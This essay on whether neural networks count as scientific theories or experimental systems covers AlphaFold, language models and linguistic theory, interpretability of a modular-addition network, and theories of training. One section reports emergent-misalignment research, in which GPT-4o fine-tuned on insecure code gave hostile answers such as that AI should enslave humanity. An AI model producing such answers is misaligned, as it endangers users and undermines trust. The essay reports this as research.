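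Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had already claimed in the 1990s to have largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures. Since 1994, a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has made such claims easier to check. Every two years, the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still working out. Modellers submit their predictions before the experimental results are available, so nobody can adjust a model to fit the answer.

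The CASP score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a model places within a strict distance of their true positions. Through the 2010s the winner typically scored between 30 and 50. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 competed with over a hundred other groups and scored 87 in the hardest category, which consists of proteins with few known relatives. Across all categories its error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the next-best group's was 2.8. To calculate the error, the assessors measure how far certain carbon atoms in the protein's backbone are from their true positions, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root. Because the distances are squared, large errors count heavily. If nine atoms out of ten were 0.5 ångströms off, an error of 2.64 in the tenth would be enough to bring the overall figure to 0.96.

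By Mayo's standard, the competition was a severe test of AlphaFold. A network that had only memorised its training structures would probably have done badly on new ones, and the competition had long exposed weak methods. But the test supported only a claim about natural proteins that biologists had chosen to study. In 2023 Nielsen described the results for mutated and artificially designed proteins as an exciting mess, with some papers reporting that AlphaFold worked well and others that it worked badly.

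Some of AlphaFold 2's apparent failures may have been errors in the structures it was judged against. It did poorly at CASP on several proteins whose reference structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that infers a structure from the way atomic nuclei respond to magnetic fields. A 2022 paper that Nielsen cites examined 904 human proteins with both an NMR structure and an AlphaFold prediction, and concluded that the predictions were usually more accurate. Mike Williamson, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to pioneer the use of NMR in structural biology, so he had little reason to be biased against it.

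Using a prediction to correct a measured structure is less odd than it sounds, because laboratories don't observe structures directly. In X-ray crystallography, researchers usually start with a guess at the structure and revise it until it accounts for the diffraction pattern. Defenders of the view can fairly say that good theories correct data. But if a prediction can overrule a measurement, scientists need another standard to decide which was wrong. Crystallographers have also begun to use AlphaFold for the initial guess, which makes the resulting structure a less independent check on AlphaFold.

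### Why Nielsen still says no

Nielsen accepts all of this and still doesn't count AlphaFold 2 as a theory in the usual sense. A model with so many learned parameters is complicated, and he would like a simple set of principles that a person could learn and use. Biologists have used its predictions to find new binding sites on proteins, which is valuable, but nobody has learned a new general principle of protein structure from it.

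He compares it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. After its games were published, the world champion Magnus Carlsen began advancing the pawn at the edge of the board much more often, apparently in imitation. A player can learn from AlphaZero that the move is good without learning why.

4gravitons' *Generalizing a Black Box Theory*, a post on a physics blog, gives a practical reason for wanting principles. Physicists can use the fields and particles of the Standard Model to work out what happens in a star or a nuclear reactor. People who try to get more out of a language model usually give it new inputs and leave its contents alone. The contrast isn't clean, according to the post, since scientists often treat a climate simulation the same way, by running it under many conditions and looking for patterns.

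Linehan could reply that Nielsen is asking for simple principles of protein structure that may not exist, a possibility Nielsen leaves open. A narrower objection doesn't depend on whether they exist. AlphaFold 2's most useful evidence includes the sequences of a protein's relatives in other species, which play no part in how the protein folds. This is some reason to doubt that AlphaFold 2 is a theory of how proteins fold, even if it is a theory of what shapes they have.

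### Networks as grammars

The corresponding argument about language has been more heated, partly because linguists already had a theory to defend. Generative linguists, whose field Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, try to state the rules that determine which sentences are possible in a language. These rules depend on structure as well as word order. In "The kid near the toys in the boxes is tired", the verb agrees with "kid", although two plural nouns are closer to it. Generative linguists argue that children hear too little speech to discover such rules unless innate constraints, known as universal grammar, narrow the possibilities.

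Baroni (2021) proposes in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* that linguists treat networks as theories too. An untrained architecture is a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars. After training on one language, the network is a grammar of that language, because it predicts which sentences an idealised speaker would accept.

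This view only makes sense if different architectures amount to different theories, and Baroni cites an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni to show that they do. They trained networks on four examples: aabaa gives b, bbabb gives a, aaaaa gives a, and bbbbb gives b. The rule could be to take the middle letter or the third letter. A longer string such as aaabaaa distinguishes the two rules, since its middle letter is b and its third is a. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, strongly favoured the middle letter, while convolutional networks trained on the same four examples strongly favoured the third.

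Baroni's best case is a prediction about people. Yair Lakretz, Baroni and others examined an older type of network, the LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time. They found that a few units carried the number of the subject (singular or plural) forward to its verb, and that these units could keep only one number at a time. In the sentence "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired," the units store "singular" at "kid", so they can't also store "plural" for "dogs". At "like", the network uses the number of the nearest noun, "toy", and wrongly predicts "likes". At "is", the stored number produces the right answer. The network should therefore do worse on "like" than on "is", although "like" is closer to its subject and one would guess it was easier. The researchers found this pattern in LSTMs and, more weakly, in people.

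The prediction was risky and turned out to be correct, though people might show the same pattern for some other reason. Lakretz and his colleagues derived it from their account of what a few units were doing, which takes only a few sentences to state. Someone could say that the theory was this short account, not the network in which they found it.

Baroni admits that work of this kind is rare. The study took about four years, and by the end many engineers considered the LSTM obsolete. He counted 13 papers on the linguistic behaviour of networks at a 2018 workshop on analysing language networks, and 12 studied LSTMs. Two years later all nine such papers studied transformers, and none gave a reason for the choice. The researchers had followed whatever worked best in applications. It is hard to treat an architecture as a theory if its supporters replace it without explaining what was wrong with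 it.

### Piantadosi against Chomsky

Piantadosi builds on Baroni's proposal and draws a much stronger conclusion, that language models refute Chomsky's approach. Nobody built the principles of generative grammar into these models, yet they write grammatical prose and handle embedded clauses. He takes this to show that a learner can discover hierarchical structure by predicting words. He adds that the models are precise enough to run on a computer and that researchers can score them against rivals. A variant of GPT-2 got nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a collection of grammatical tests, while supporters of generative grammars had apparently not entered any grammars.

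To explain how fitting parameters can amount to choosing a theory, he imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared. The physicist writes down a formula that covers both possibilities,

$$F = \alpha\,\frac{1}{r} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{r^2}$$

and fits $\alpha$ to the data. At $r = 2$ the first law gives a force of 0.5 and the second gives 0.25, so a measurement of 0.25 makes $\alpha$ zero and selects the second law. (A measurement at $r = 1$ would be useless, because both laws give 1.) Piantadosi then rewrites the formula so that nobody could see at a glance what $\alpha$ means. It still makes the same predictions, and the theory is still in there. He thinks a language model is like this, with billions of parameters in place of one.

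Chomsky has dismissed such models as equivalent to a physical theory in which "Anything goes." Piantadosi correctly replies that a trained model performs one specific computation, which is why a trained network resembles a single ellipse in Popper's example. The untrained architecture is more flexible, but Piantadosi points out that flexible architectures still differ in how well they learn language, and that researchers can learn from the differences.

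Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, think that Piantadosi's gravity example works against him. The physicist already had two laws from classical mechanics in mind, and the fitting only chose between them. They say a better comparison is the motion of three bodies under gravity, for which no general formula exists and which networks can now predict quite well. Nobody concludes that the network should replace Newton's theory. This is a good reply to the claim that predictive success makes something a theory, but it assumes that linguistics already has a theory comparable to Newton's, which Piantadosi disputes.

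Their argument about children is stronger. A child hears at most about ten million words a year, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 30,000 years' worth. Piantadosi acknowledges the gap and predicts that small changes to the architecture will let models learn from far less data. Kodner and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because someone has built in the right constraints, and they ask how those would differ from universal grammar. The disagreement is then about whether the constraints are specific to language. A general preference for hierarchical patterns, like the one transformers showed on the strings of letters, would not clearly prove either side right.

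Kodner and colleagues also reported that four decades of networks, including recent and much more accurate ones, had failed to reproduce an imbalance in children's mistakes. Young children add the regular ending to irregular verbs, as in "feeled", in about 5 to 10% of cases. The opposite mistake, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", occurs in only about 0.2% of cases in English.

The dispute is now partly about how linguists should work. According to Ramchand (2025), the linguist Cristiano Chesi wants generative grammarians to state their theories precisely enough to compete with language models on a standard dataset. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, responds that the field's crisis has little to do with rigour and reflects the limited social ambitions of generative linguists.

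### A model without a theory

A weaker claim avoids many of these objections. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, argues that a language model is a scientific model, a structure that scientists study in place of something in the world. In his view, it represents a public language, the language a community shares, rather than a speaker's mental mechanisms. Scientists still have to build the theory of that language. An unrealistic amount of training data matters much less on this account, because the account doesn't depend on the model learning English as a child does.

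Ladyman and Nefdt use the orbit of Mercury to illustrate the difference between a model and a theory. Newton's theory consists of laws of motion and gravitation. To apply it, an astronomer also needs a model, in which Mercury and the Sun are points with certain masses, positions and speeds. A model can predict well without representing causes, as the best Earth-centred models of the planets did. It can also contain parts that don't represent anything, which Ladyman and Nefdt call surplus structure. They conclude that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language even if they don't reveal its mechanisms.

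Millière (2024) suggests in *Language Models as Models of Language* that networks can also serve as idealised learners. Researchers can control exactly what data a network receives and then see whether it acquires a rule that linguists thought had to be innate. Here the hypothesis about learning serves as the theory, and the network is a way to test it.

In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) also think that language models are informative but not a complete theory of language. They expect linguists to still need concepts such as "grammatical subject", even if these match a network's workings only roughly. An explanation of verb agreement that listed the activity of thousands of units and never mentioned subjects might be accurate, but it would be too unwieldy to use and would not carry over to other cases. If they are right,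 Piantadosi's claim that hierarchy doesn't have to be built in can still stand, but it doesn't make linguistic theory unnecessary.

### What the view needs

Anyone who calls a network a theory has to say what it is a theory of. For AlphaFold 2, a defensible answer is the structures of natural proteins. For a language model, the candidates include text on the internet, a public language, the knowledge in a speaker's head and the way children acquire it. The same evidence can count against a theory of one but not a theory of another. The missing "feeled" errors, for example, are a problem for a theory of how children learn but not for a theory of written English. Grindrod reports a similar point from the philosopher Gabe Dupre. Linguists may set aside an ordinary question like "You're going where?" as an exception because including it would complicate the grammar too much, whereas a network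 learns to predict it along with everything else.

The theory also has to be able to fail a test. A single trained network can, as AlphaFold 2 could have at CASP14. A claim about networks in general is much harder to refute, because a supporter can always answer that the next architecture will do better. Kodner and colleagues accept that the failure of a particular network doesn't discredit the whole class. Supporters would therefore need to commit to an architecture and its training data before the test, a commitment that Baroni found missing.

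Finally, someone has to decide which parts of the network belong to the theory and how to interpret its output. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$, which is 64 times lower, because the words are rarer. If these probabilities were judgements of grammar, GPT-2 would have ranked the sentences the wrong way round. Researchers instead compare sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". In one set of such tests, GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability every time with plural subjects and 79% of the time with singular subjects. People get about 85% right. This method of interpreting the output is reasonable, but it comes from the researchers rather than the network.

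Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, points out that a network's inputs and outputs stand for definite things in the world, but that scientists have no general justification for assuming that its internal units and weights do. He classes networks with highly idealised models, such as those that represent a flowing liquid as particles hopping around a grid. Such a model can be useful for studying liquids, but taking the grid literally would lead to false conclusions about what liquids are made of.

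A supporter could respond that only the network's outputs count, which for AlphaFold 2 are the predicted structures. But DeepMind has published a database of about 215 million of these. If the outputs are all that matter, the database is as much a theory of those proteins as the network that produced it, and few people would call a database a theory. The network can also predict structures for proteins that aren't in the database. Whatever lets it do so is somewhere in its 93 million parameters, and a supporter who wants to call that the theory has to distinguish it from the rest.

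## The view that a trained network is an experimental system

Researchers can find out which parts of AlphaFold 2 produce its predictions by changing something and observing how the predictions change. They experiment on the network as a physiologist experiments on a rat, and their theory is what they can say about it afterwards. They don't have to claim that the network itself is a theory of proteins.

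The psychologist Michael McCloskey argued for this view when connectionists were presenting their networks as explanations of how people read and remember. In *Networks and Theories* (McCloskey, 1991), he says that a network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, but that it can still help people develop theories. In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, Green (2001) summarises McCloskey's proposal as the idea that networks are models of people in the sense that laboratory animals are. Researchers do things to an animal that would be impractical or unethical to do to a person, then generalise from the results.

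In some respects a network is a better experimental subject than an animal. A biologist who removes part of a rat's brain has to compare that rat with other rats, or with itself before the operation, and neither comparison is perfect. An experimenter can copy a trained network exactly and damage one copy, so that the damage is the only difference between the two. The experimenter can also read every activation, which is the value a unit takes for a given input, without disturbing the network. Experimenters can also train a network a second time without some of its data, such as sentences with relative clauses, but they can't repeat a child's upbringing with a similar change.

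### Experiment or simulation?

Green didn't think the comparison with animals worked. Rats and people share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, which is a reason to expect, for example, that the same laws of conditioning hold for both. Networks have no history in common with people, so Green saw no basis for generalising from one to the other. He also doubted that the work was empirical. A network is a formal system and running it is a calculation, so in his view looking at the result is no more an observation than looking at a mathematician's finished answer.

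Philosophers of science have drawn a similar line between experiments and computer simulations. Morgan, in *Experiments versus models*, describes an experiment as a version of the real world captured in a laboratory, and a model as an artificial world built to represent the real one. She concludes that experiments can support stronger inferences about the world. Guala (2002), in *Models, Simulations, and Experiments*, argues that the same material causes are at work in an experiment and its target, whereas a simulation resembles its target only in form. For example, towing a small wooden hull through a tank tests it in real water, while a computer calculation only represents the water's flow.

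Parker (2009) disagrees in *Does matter really matter?*, calling computer simulation studies material experiments "in a straightforward sense" because the experimenter intervenes on a physical system, the programmed computer. Whether the results apply to anything else is a separate question.

Most of this debate is about programs that stand in for something else. Beisbart gives the example of a cosmologist who starts a program with an almost even distribution of matter and sees what structure forms. Nothing the cosmologist does to the program affects the universe. But if someone wants to know how a particular network adds two numbers, the network on the computer is what they are studying. The experimenter intervenes on it and observes how it reacts, without having to infer anything about a target from a representation. By Morgan's, Guala's or Parker's standard, this is an experiment.

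The same network is much closer to a simulation when someone uses it to draw conclusions about children or proteins, and Green's demand for a relevant similarity then applies fully. A small network that stands in for a larger one is more like the rat. If the two have similar architectures and training, there is some reason to expect them to behave similarly, though perhaps not enough.

In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini classify machine learning as modelling, not material experimentation. But they are writing about scientists who use networks to predict something else, and they accept that modelling can include experiments, since a model is a kind of representation and an experiment is a kind of activity.

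Green's point about calculation is harder to answer. Once the data, seed and rest of the recipe are fixed, a training run can in principle have only one result. But nobody knows that result before running it, and it can contradict what the experimenter believed, which is all that Mayo's definition of a severe test requires. Many of these calculations also start from measurements. A network trained on 170,000 protein structures would be different if proteins were different. Green's description fits best when the training data consist of sums, because those follow from arithmetic alone.

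### Changing the training data

Researchers can experiment on the training data by removing or altering part of it and training a new network with the rest of the recipe unchanged. They then compare this network with a control trained on the original data.

The OpenFold team did this to test how well a network like AlphaFold 2 handles kinds of protein it was not trained on. As Nielsen reports, they used a standard classification of proteins by topology, which is roughly how the parts of the chain are arranged and connected. They removed 95% of the topologies from the training set and trained a new network from scratch. It performed about as well as AlphaFold 1, a level that would have been state of the art a couple of years before AlphaFold 2.

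They also trained networks on random samples of the known structures. A network trained on only 1,000 structures did slightly better than AlphaFold 1. One trained on 10,000, about 6% of the full set, performed comparably to the full OpenFold.

Removing most topologies also removes many structures, so the loss of accuracy in that experiment could have come from having fewer examples or less varied ones. Removing 94% of the examples at random did little harm, so if the experiment on topologies left at least 10,000 structures, lack of variety is the more likely cause.

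Both results are strong evidence against the idea that such a network just looks up the most similar shape in its training data, because a network that did so would have performed badly without most of the shapes. One possible explanation is that proteins with different overall arrangements share many smaller pieces, such as helices. However, the researchers restricted only the known structures, so the network could presumably still use the sequences of a protein's relatives, which are also evidence about the protein's shape.

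Linguists have used the same design to study what a learner can work out about a construction it has never encountered. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, chose phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun. They removed these phrases from a corpus about as large as a child's experience of language and trained transformers on the rest. As a control, they trained other networks on corpora in which scrambled versions, such as "a five beautiful days", replaced the real phrases. The networks that had never seen the real construction still learned it better than the control networks learned the scrambled ones. Further deletions suggested that they had generalised from related, more common phrases like "a few days".

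Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a wide range of constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training*, using both LSTMs and transformers. The transformers predicted text better overall, but both kinds of network did equally and surprisingly well on grammatical tests of the constructions the researchers had filtered out.

As Millière suggested, such experiments can test whether a rule has to be innate. The networks don't have to resemble children for this, because any learner that acquires the rule from ordinary input, without having it built in, is a counterexample. The experiments don't show that children learn the construction in the same way, and anyone who draws that conclusion still has to answer Green's objection.

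### An effect nobody designed

Researchers can also intervene on a trained network by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the network sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o gave essentially none.

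The experiment had two controls. Fine-tuning on any code might have had this effect, so the researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on secure code. They also fine-tuned a copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. Neither copy gave hostile answers in this way. The second control is more informative because the code was the same, so the flaws in the code can't have been enough to cause the effect. The context in which the network learned to produce them must have mattered.

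Morgan's defence of experiments also relies on surprise. *The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) summarises her view as holding that experiments can confound us, whereas simulations can merely surprise us. French and Murphy extend the discussion to theoretical derivations, so a result can be surprising even if Green is right that it is only a calculation. *The Argument from Surprise* (Currie, 2017) defines an investigation as able to be productively surprising if its results can conflict with expectations that many people hold, so the definition doesn't depend on one person's psychology.

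Emergent misalignment meets this definition easily. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. No accepted theory of fine-tuning predicted it, and the people who wrote the insecure examples hadn't put hostility towards humans into them.

The term "model organism" in that paper's title comes from biology, where it refers to species such as the fruit fly that researchers study to learn about others. Here the small networks stand in for larger networks, which makes the analogy safer than McCloskey's. Turner and colleagues used new datasets, including one of bad medical advice, and found the effect in three families of language models and in networks with as few as half a billion parameters. They also addressed the possible objection that fine-tuning had simply broken the networks.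 In their experiments 99% of a fine-tuned network's answers were coherent, compared with only 67% in the earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reversed the effect by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. They also looked for its cause inside the network and found a feature, a direction in the activations, that was associated with it. Strengthening this feature made a normal network's answers worse, and weakening it made a misaligned network's answers better.

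### Removing and swapping parts

Two common ways of intervening inside a network are ablation and activation patching. In ablation, the experimenter runs the network on a set of inputs and records its loss, then runs the same inputs again with the activation of one part, such as a single unit, set to zero or to its average over many inputs. The rest of the network is calculated as usual. If the loss goes up, something later in the network was using that part. As a control, the experimenter does the same to parts that should be irrelevant, because almost any machine works worse when enough of it is damaged.

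In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green in effect proposed testing whether a theory needs one of its parts by asking what would happen without it. He described a grammar program with a rule that attaches nouns to noun phrases. If someone asks what the rule is for, the answer is that the program produces ungrammatical sentences without it. Green thought that unit 123 of a network, however, was probably for nothing in particular, and that the network would do just as well without it.

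Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. Suppose a language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The experimenter runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and saves one unit's activation. The experimenter then runs "The keys to the cabinet" again, overwrites that unit's activation with the saved value, and lets the later layers run as usual. If "is" now has the higher probability, the unit carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. A good control is to patch in the activation from "The locks to the cabinet". Its subject is a different word but still plural, so "are" should remain more probable.

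Patching often gives more specific information than ablation. It can show what an activation represents, whereas ablation mainly shows that the activation matters. Patching also inserts a value that the unit takes for some input, while the zero used in ablation may be a value it never takes.

### A network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used ablations to check an account of how a whole small network works. The network's task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For instance, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 more than a full turn, so the answer is 17.

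The network, a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units, was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nielsen says that Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum spent weeks looking inside the network to find out what had changed.

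They found that the network was adding by rotation. It places each number $x$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi kx/113$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. With $k = 1$ the numbers go round the circle once, like the hours on a clock, and with $k = 14$ they go round 14 times. At $k = 14$, the number 50 is 22/113 of a turn from the start, and 80 is 103/113 of a turn. Adding these angles gives 125/113 of a turn, which is a full turn plus 12/113, the position of 17.

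The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and it combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

It then gives each possible answer $z$ a score. For each frequency that the network uses, the score includes a multiple of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(50+80-z)}{113}\right)$$

For $z = 17$, the part in brackets is 113, which cancels with the 113 below it and leaves $\cos(2\pi k)$. An angle of $2\pi k$ is $k$ complete turns, so the cosine is 1, its maximum, whatever the frequency. For every other answer, $50 + 80 - z$ is not a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime, multiplying by a $k$ between 1 and 112 can't produce one either. The angle is therefore never a whole number of turns, so the cosine is less than 1.

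One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With $k = 14$, the answer 25 scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $k = 35$, the answer 25 scores −0.990, which almost cancels its score from $k = 14$. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer, 17, would score 5, 25 would score about 1.4, and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

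Nanda and colleagues already had good evidence for this account from regular waves at these frequencies in the weights and activations. But a network might contain such waves without using them. To check, they broke the output scores down into waves of different frequencies and removed some of them. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When they kept only the components for the five frequencies, 40 out of 12,769, the loss was 70% lower than the intact network's loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

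They also intervened earlier in the network, on the hidden units. According to their account, the final weights use only ten directions in these units' activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. The loss halved when they kept only these directions, and rose to 5.27 when they removed only these directions. Giving all 113 answers the same probability would yield a lower loss, 4.73.

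These were severe tests, because a network that added in some other way would very probably have failed after losing over 99% of the components of its scores. The account of the individual units is less complete. A simple formula with a single frequency described 433 of the 512 hidden units well. Replacing the activations of those units with the formula's values, while leaving the other 79 unchanged, raised the loss by only 3%.

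Green may have been right about unit 123, since 44 hidden units contribute to frequency 14 and the network might well work without one of them. But each frequency has a specific function, and removing one causes the kind of damage that the account predicts. The researchers had to look at combinations of units to find the parts with specific functions.

Nobody had designed the network to add in this way. Nielsen quotes Nanda as saying, "I did not predict or understand this algorithm in advance". Rosenblatt's complaint about networks designed to compute a chosen function therefore doesn't apply to it.

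Nanda and colleagues used the same ablations to study training. At many points during training, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes, this loss rose while the ordinary training loss and the loss on new sums stayed flat. The network was therefore coming to depend on rotation long before its answers to new sums improved. That improvement came suddenly, as the network lost what it had memorised.

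They attributed this to weight decay, a part of the training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, because the rotation method works with smaller weights than memorising does. When they tested this explanation by changing the training rule, the improvement took much longer with less weight decay and never happened without weight decay or a similar penalty. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to show that analysing a network's parts can reveal how it learns as well as how it works once trained.

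### One network or a class of networks

The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 belong to one trained network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks Nanda and colleagues analysed used between three and eight frequencies. The exact list therefore varies between networks, a bit like the pattern of veins in rats' ears. The claim that networks trained in this way add by rotation is more interesting, but ablations on a single network can't establish it.

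The main difficulty for the experimental view is deciding whether it is about a single network or the class of networks that the same training recipe generates. Biologists can usually generalize from a few dissected rats because they already know that rats have much the same anatomy. Nobody knows this in advance about networks from the same recipe. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results when they changed the number of layers, the prime or the amount of training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tries to explain mathematically why training two-layer networks from random starting weights reliably produces these waves. However, changing the hyperparameters can produce networks that add by a different method.

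The difficulty is more serious for some interventions than for others. Removing topologies or phrases from the training data changes the training recipe, so the conclusion has to be about recipes, as Rosenblatt's was. The experimenter then needs several runs with each recipe to be sure that the difference isn't due to the seed, which takes a lot of compute for large networks. Results from ablation and patching apply only to the network tested, unless further work shows that they hold for others. The effect found in the first experiments on emergent misalignment could have been an oddity of GPT-4o and a few other models, but replications in smaller networks made that much less likely.

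A result about one network can still be useful. Neurologists learn from single patients with unusual injuries, although they have to be careful about generalizing to other people. A language model used by millions of people is also a single trained network, and its developers have good reason to study how it works, even if the same recipe with another seed would have produced a network that works differently.

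## The view that training itself can have a theory with few quantities

Rosenblatt hoped for laws about whole classes of networks, modeled on statistical mechanics. In April 2026, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve colleagues revived that hope for modern networks in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. (Deep learning is the usual name for training networks with several layers.) They argue that a theory of training is already emerging and suggest calling it learning mechanics. It would describe training recipes and what happens when someone runs them, but would explain little about how proteins fold or how one particular network adds two numbers.

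Simon and colleagues base their optimism on the fact that "Nothing about the learning process is hidden". People who train a network wrote the update rule themselves and can record every weight at every step, whereas physicists had to infer the laws of motion from what they observed. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. Billions of weights affect one another, and nobody has managed to describe the structure of the data simply.

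Knowing a system's rule exactly may still give little ability to predict its behavior. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a rule from population biology that takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 becomes 0.530, while 0.52 becomes 0.996. They also point out that a system's totals can be tractable even when its details are hopeless to follow. Biologists have equations for how the fox and rabbit populations in a wood rise and fall, though nobody can write a formula for what happens to each animal.

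Learning mechanics depends on training being describable with few quantities. It studies macroscopic quantities, such as the loss, that summarize a whole network or training run. Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the actual rules of training and makes numerical predictions that simple experiments can check. A single theory should cover the course of training, the activations inside the network and the final weights, leaving out enough detail to stay simple. Engineers should be able to use it, for instance to spend less time tuning hyperparameters. Simon and colleagues also want its limits stated explicitly, and they expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks.

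Proponents of this view offer five lines of evidence: simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, limits in which a network becomes infinitely large, simple laws found by measurement, rules for setting hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks, such as similar internal representations.

### The charge of alchemy

The lack of a theory had already caused a public quarrel. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. In a talk prepared with Recht, he said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy and glassmaking. He thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. He asked for more simple experiments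 and simple theorems.

One of Rahimi's own examples was a very simple network with two layers, whose units just added up their weighted inputs. Gradient descent made quick progress at first and then almost none, although an older algorithm found a much better solution in a few steps. He complained that people were using gradient descent to build enormous systems when they couldn't explain how it behaved on this problem.

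Yann LeCun, who had founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, replied online that the charge was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years when theory could not yet explain their good results.

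Rahimi's complaint was partly that people weren't doing the simple experiments from which a theory could grow, and LeCun's point about the steam engine, though correct, doesn't answer it. Simon and colleagues also use the steam engine, as a reason to expect that a theory will follow, and they concede that the training of large models "remains more alchemy than science". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two reasons why the charge of alchemy has persisted. It is often unclear whether a network's behavior comes from single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training rule or the data. Researchers have also had less need to find out, because making networks bigger has worked so well.

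### A network that can be solved

A theory of networks like Rahimi's had existed for four years when he gave his talk. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks, whose units pass on a weighted sum of their inputs unchanged. Such a network can compute only what a single layer of weights could, no matter how many layers it has. Its training is more complicated than a single layer's, because weights in different layers multiply one another.

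The smallest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output. If the two weights are $a$ and $b$, the output is $ab$ times the input. Suppose the right answer is $s$ times the input. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab)$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale and $s - ab$ is the remaining error. How fast each weight changes also depends on the size of the other weight. If both are close to zero, neither changes much, however large the error is.

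If the two weights start out equal, their product $u = ab$ follows a single equation,

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

While $u$ is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$. As it approaches $s$, the growth dies away. The exact solution is

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value.

Now suppose a slightly larger network has to learn that one output is four times the first input and that another output equals the second input, which is unrelated to the first. These patterns have strengths 4 and 1. Let $\tau = 1$ and $u_0 = 0.001$. The strong pattern reaches half its final size at about $t = 1.04$, when the weak one is at 0.8% of its final size. By $t = 2$ the network has learned the strong pattern almost perfectly, but the weak one has only reached 5%. The weak pattern reaches half its final size at about $t = 3.45$.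 The loss therefore falls, stays nearly flat for a while, and falls again, and someone watching it might well decide during the flat part that training had finished.

In real data, the patterns are usually mixtures of many inputs and outputs. Saxe and colleagues assume the inputs are uncorrelated, which researchers can often arrange by preprocessing. A standard technique for matrices then splits the relation between inputs and outputs into independent modes, each with its own strength $s$. In data about living things, for example, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. The network would learn the broad distinction first, and Saxe and colleagues note that infants' concepts also develop from broad to fine. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) uses this to propose a theory of how people acquire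 concepts.

A mode of strength $s$ takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$ to learn. In Rahimi's example, the strongest mode was about $10^{20}$ times as strong as the weakest, so there was no reason to expect gradient descent to learn the weakest modes.

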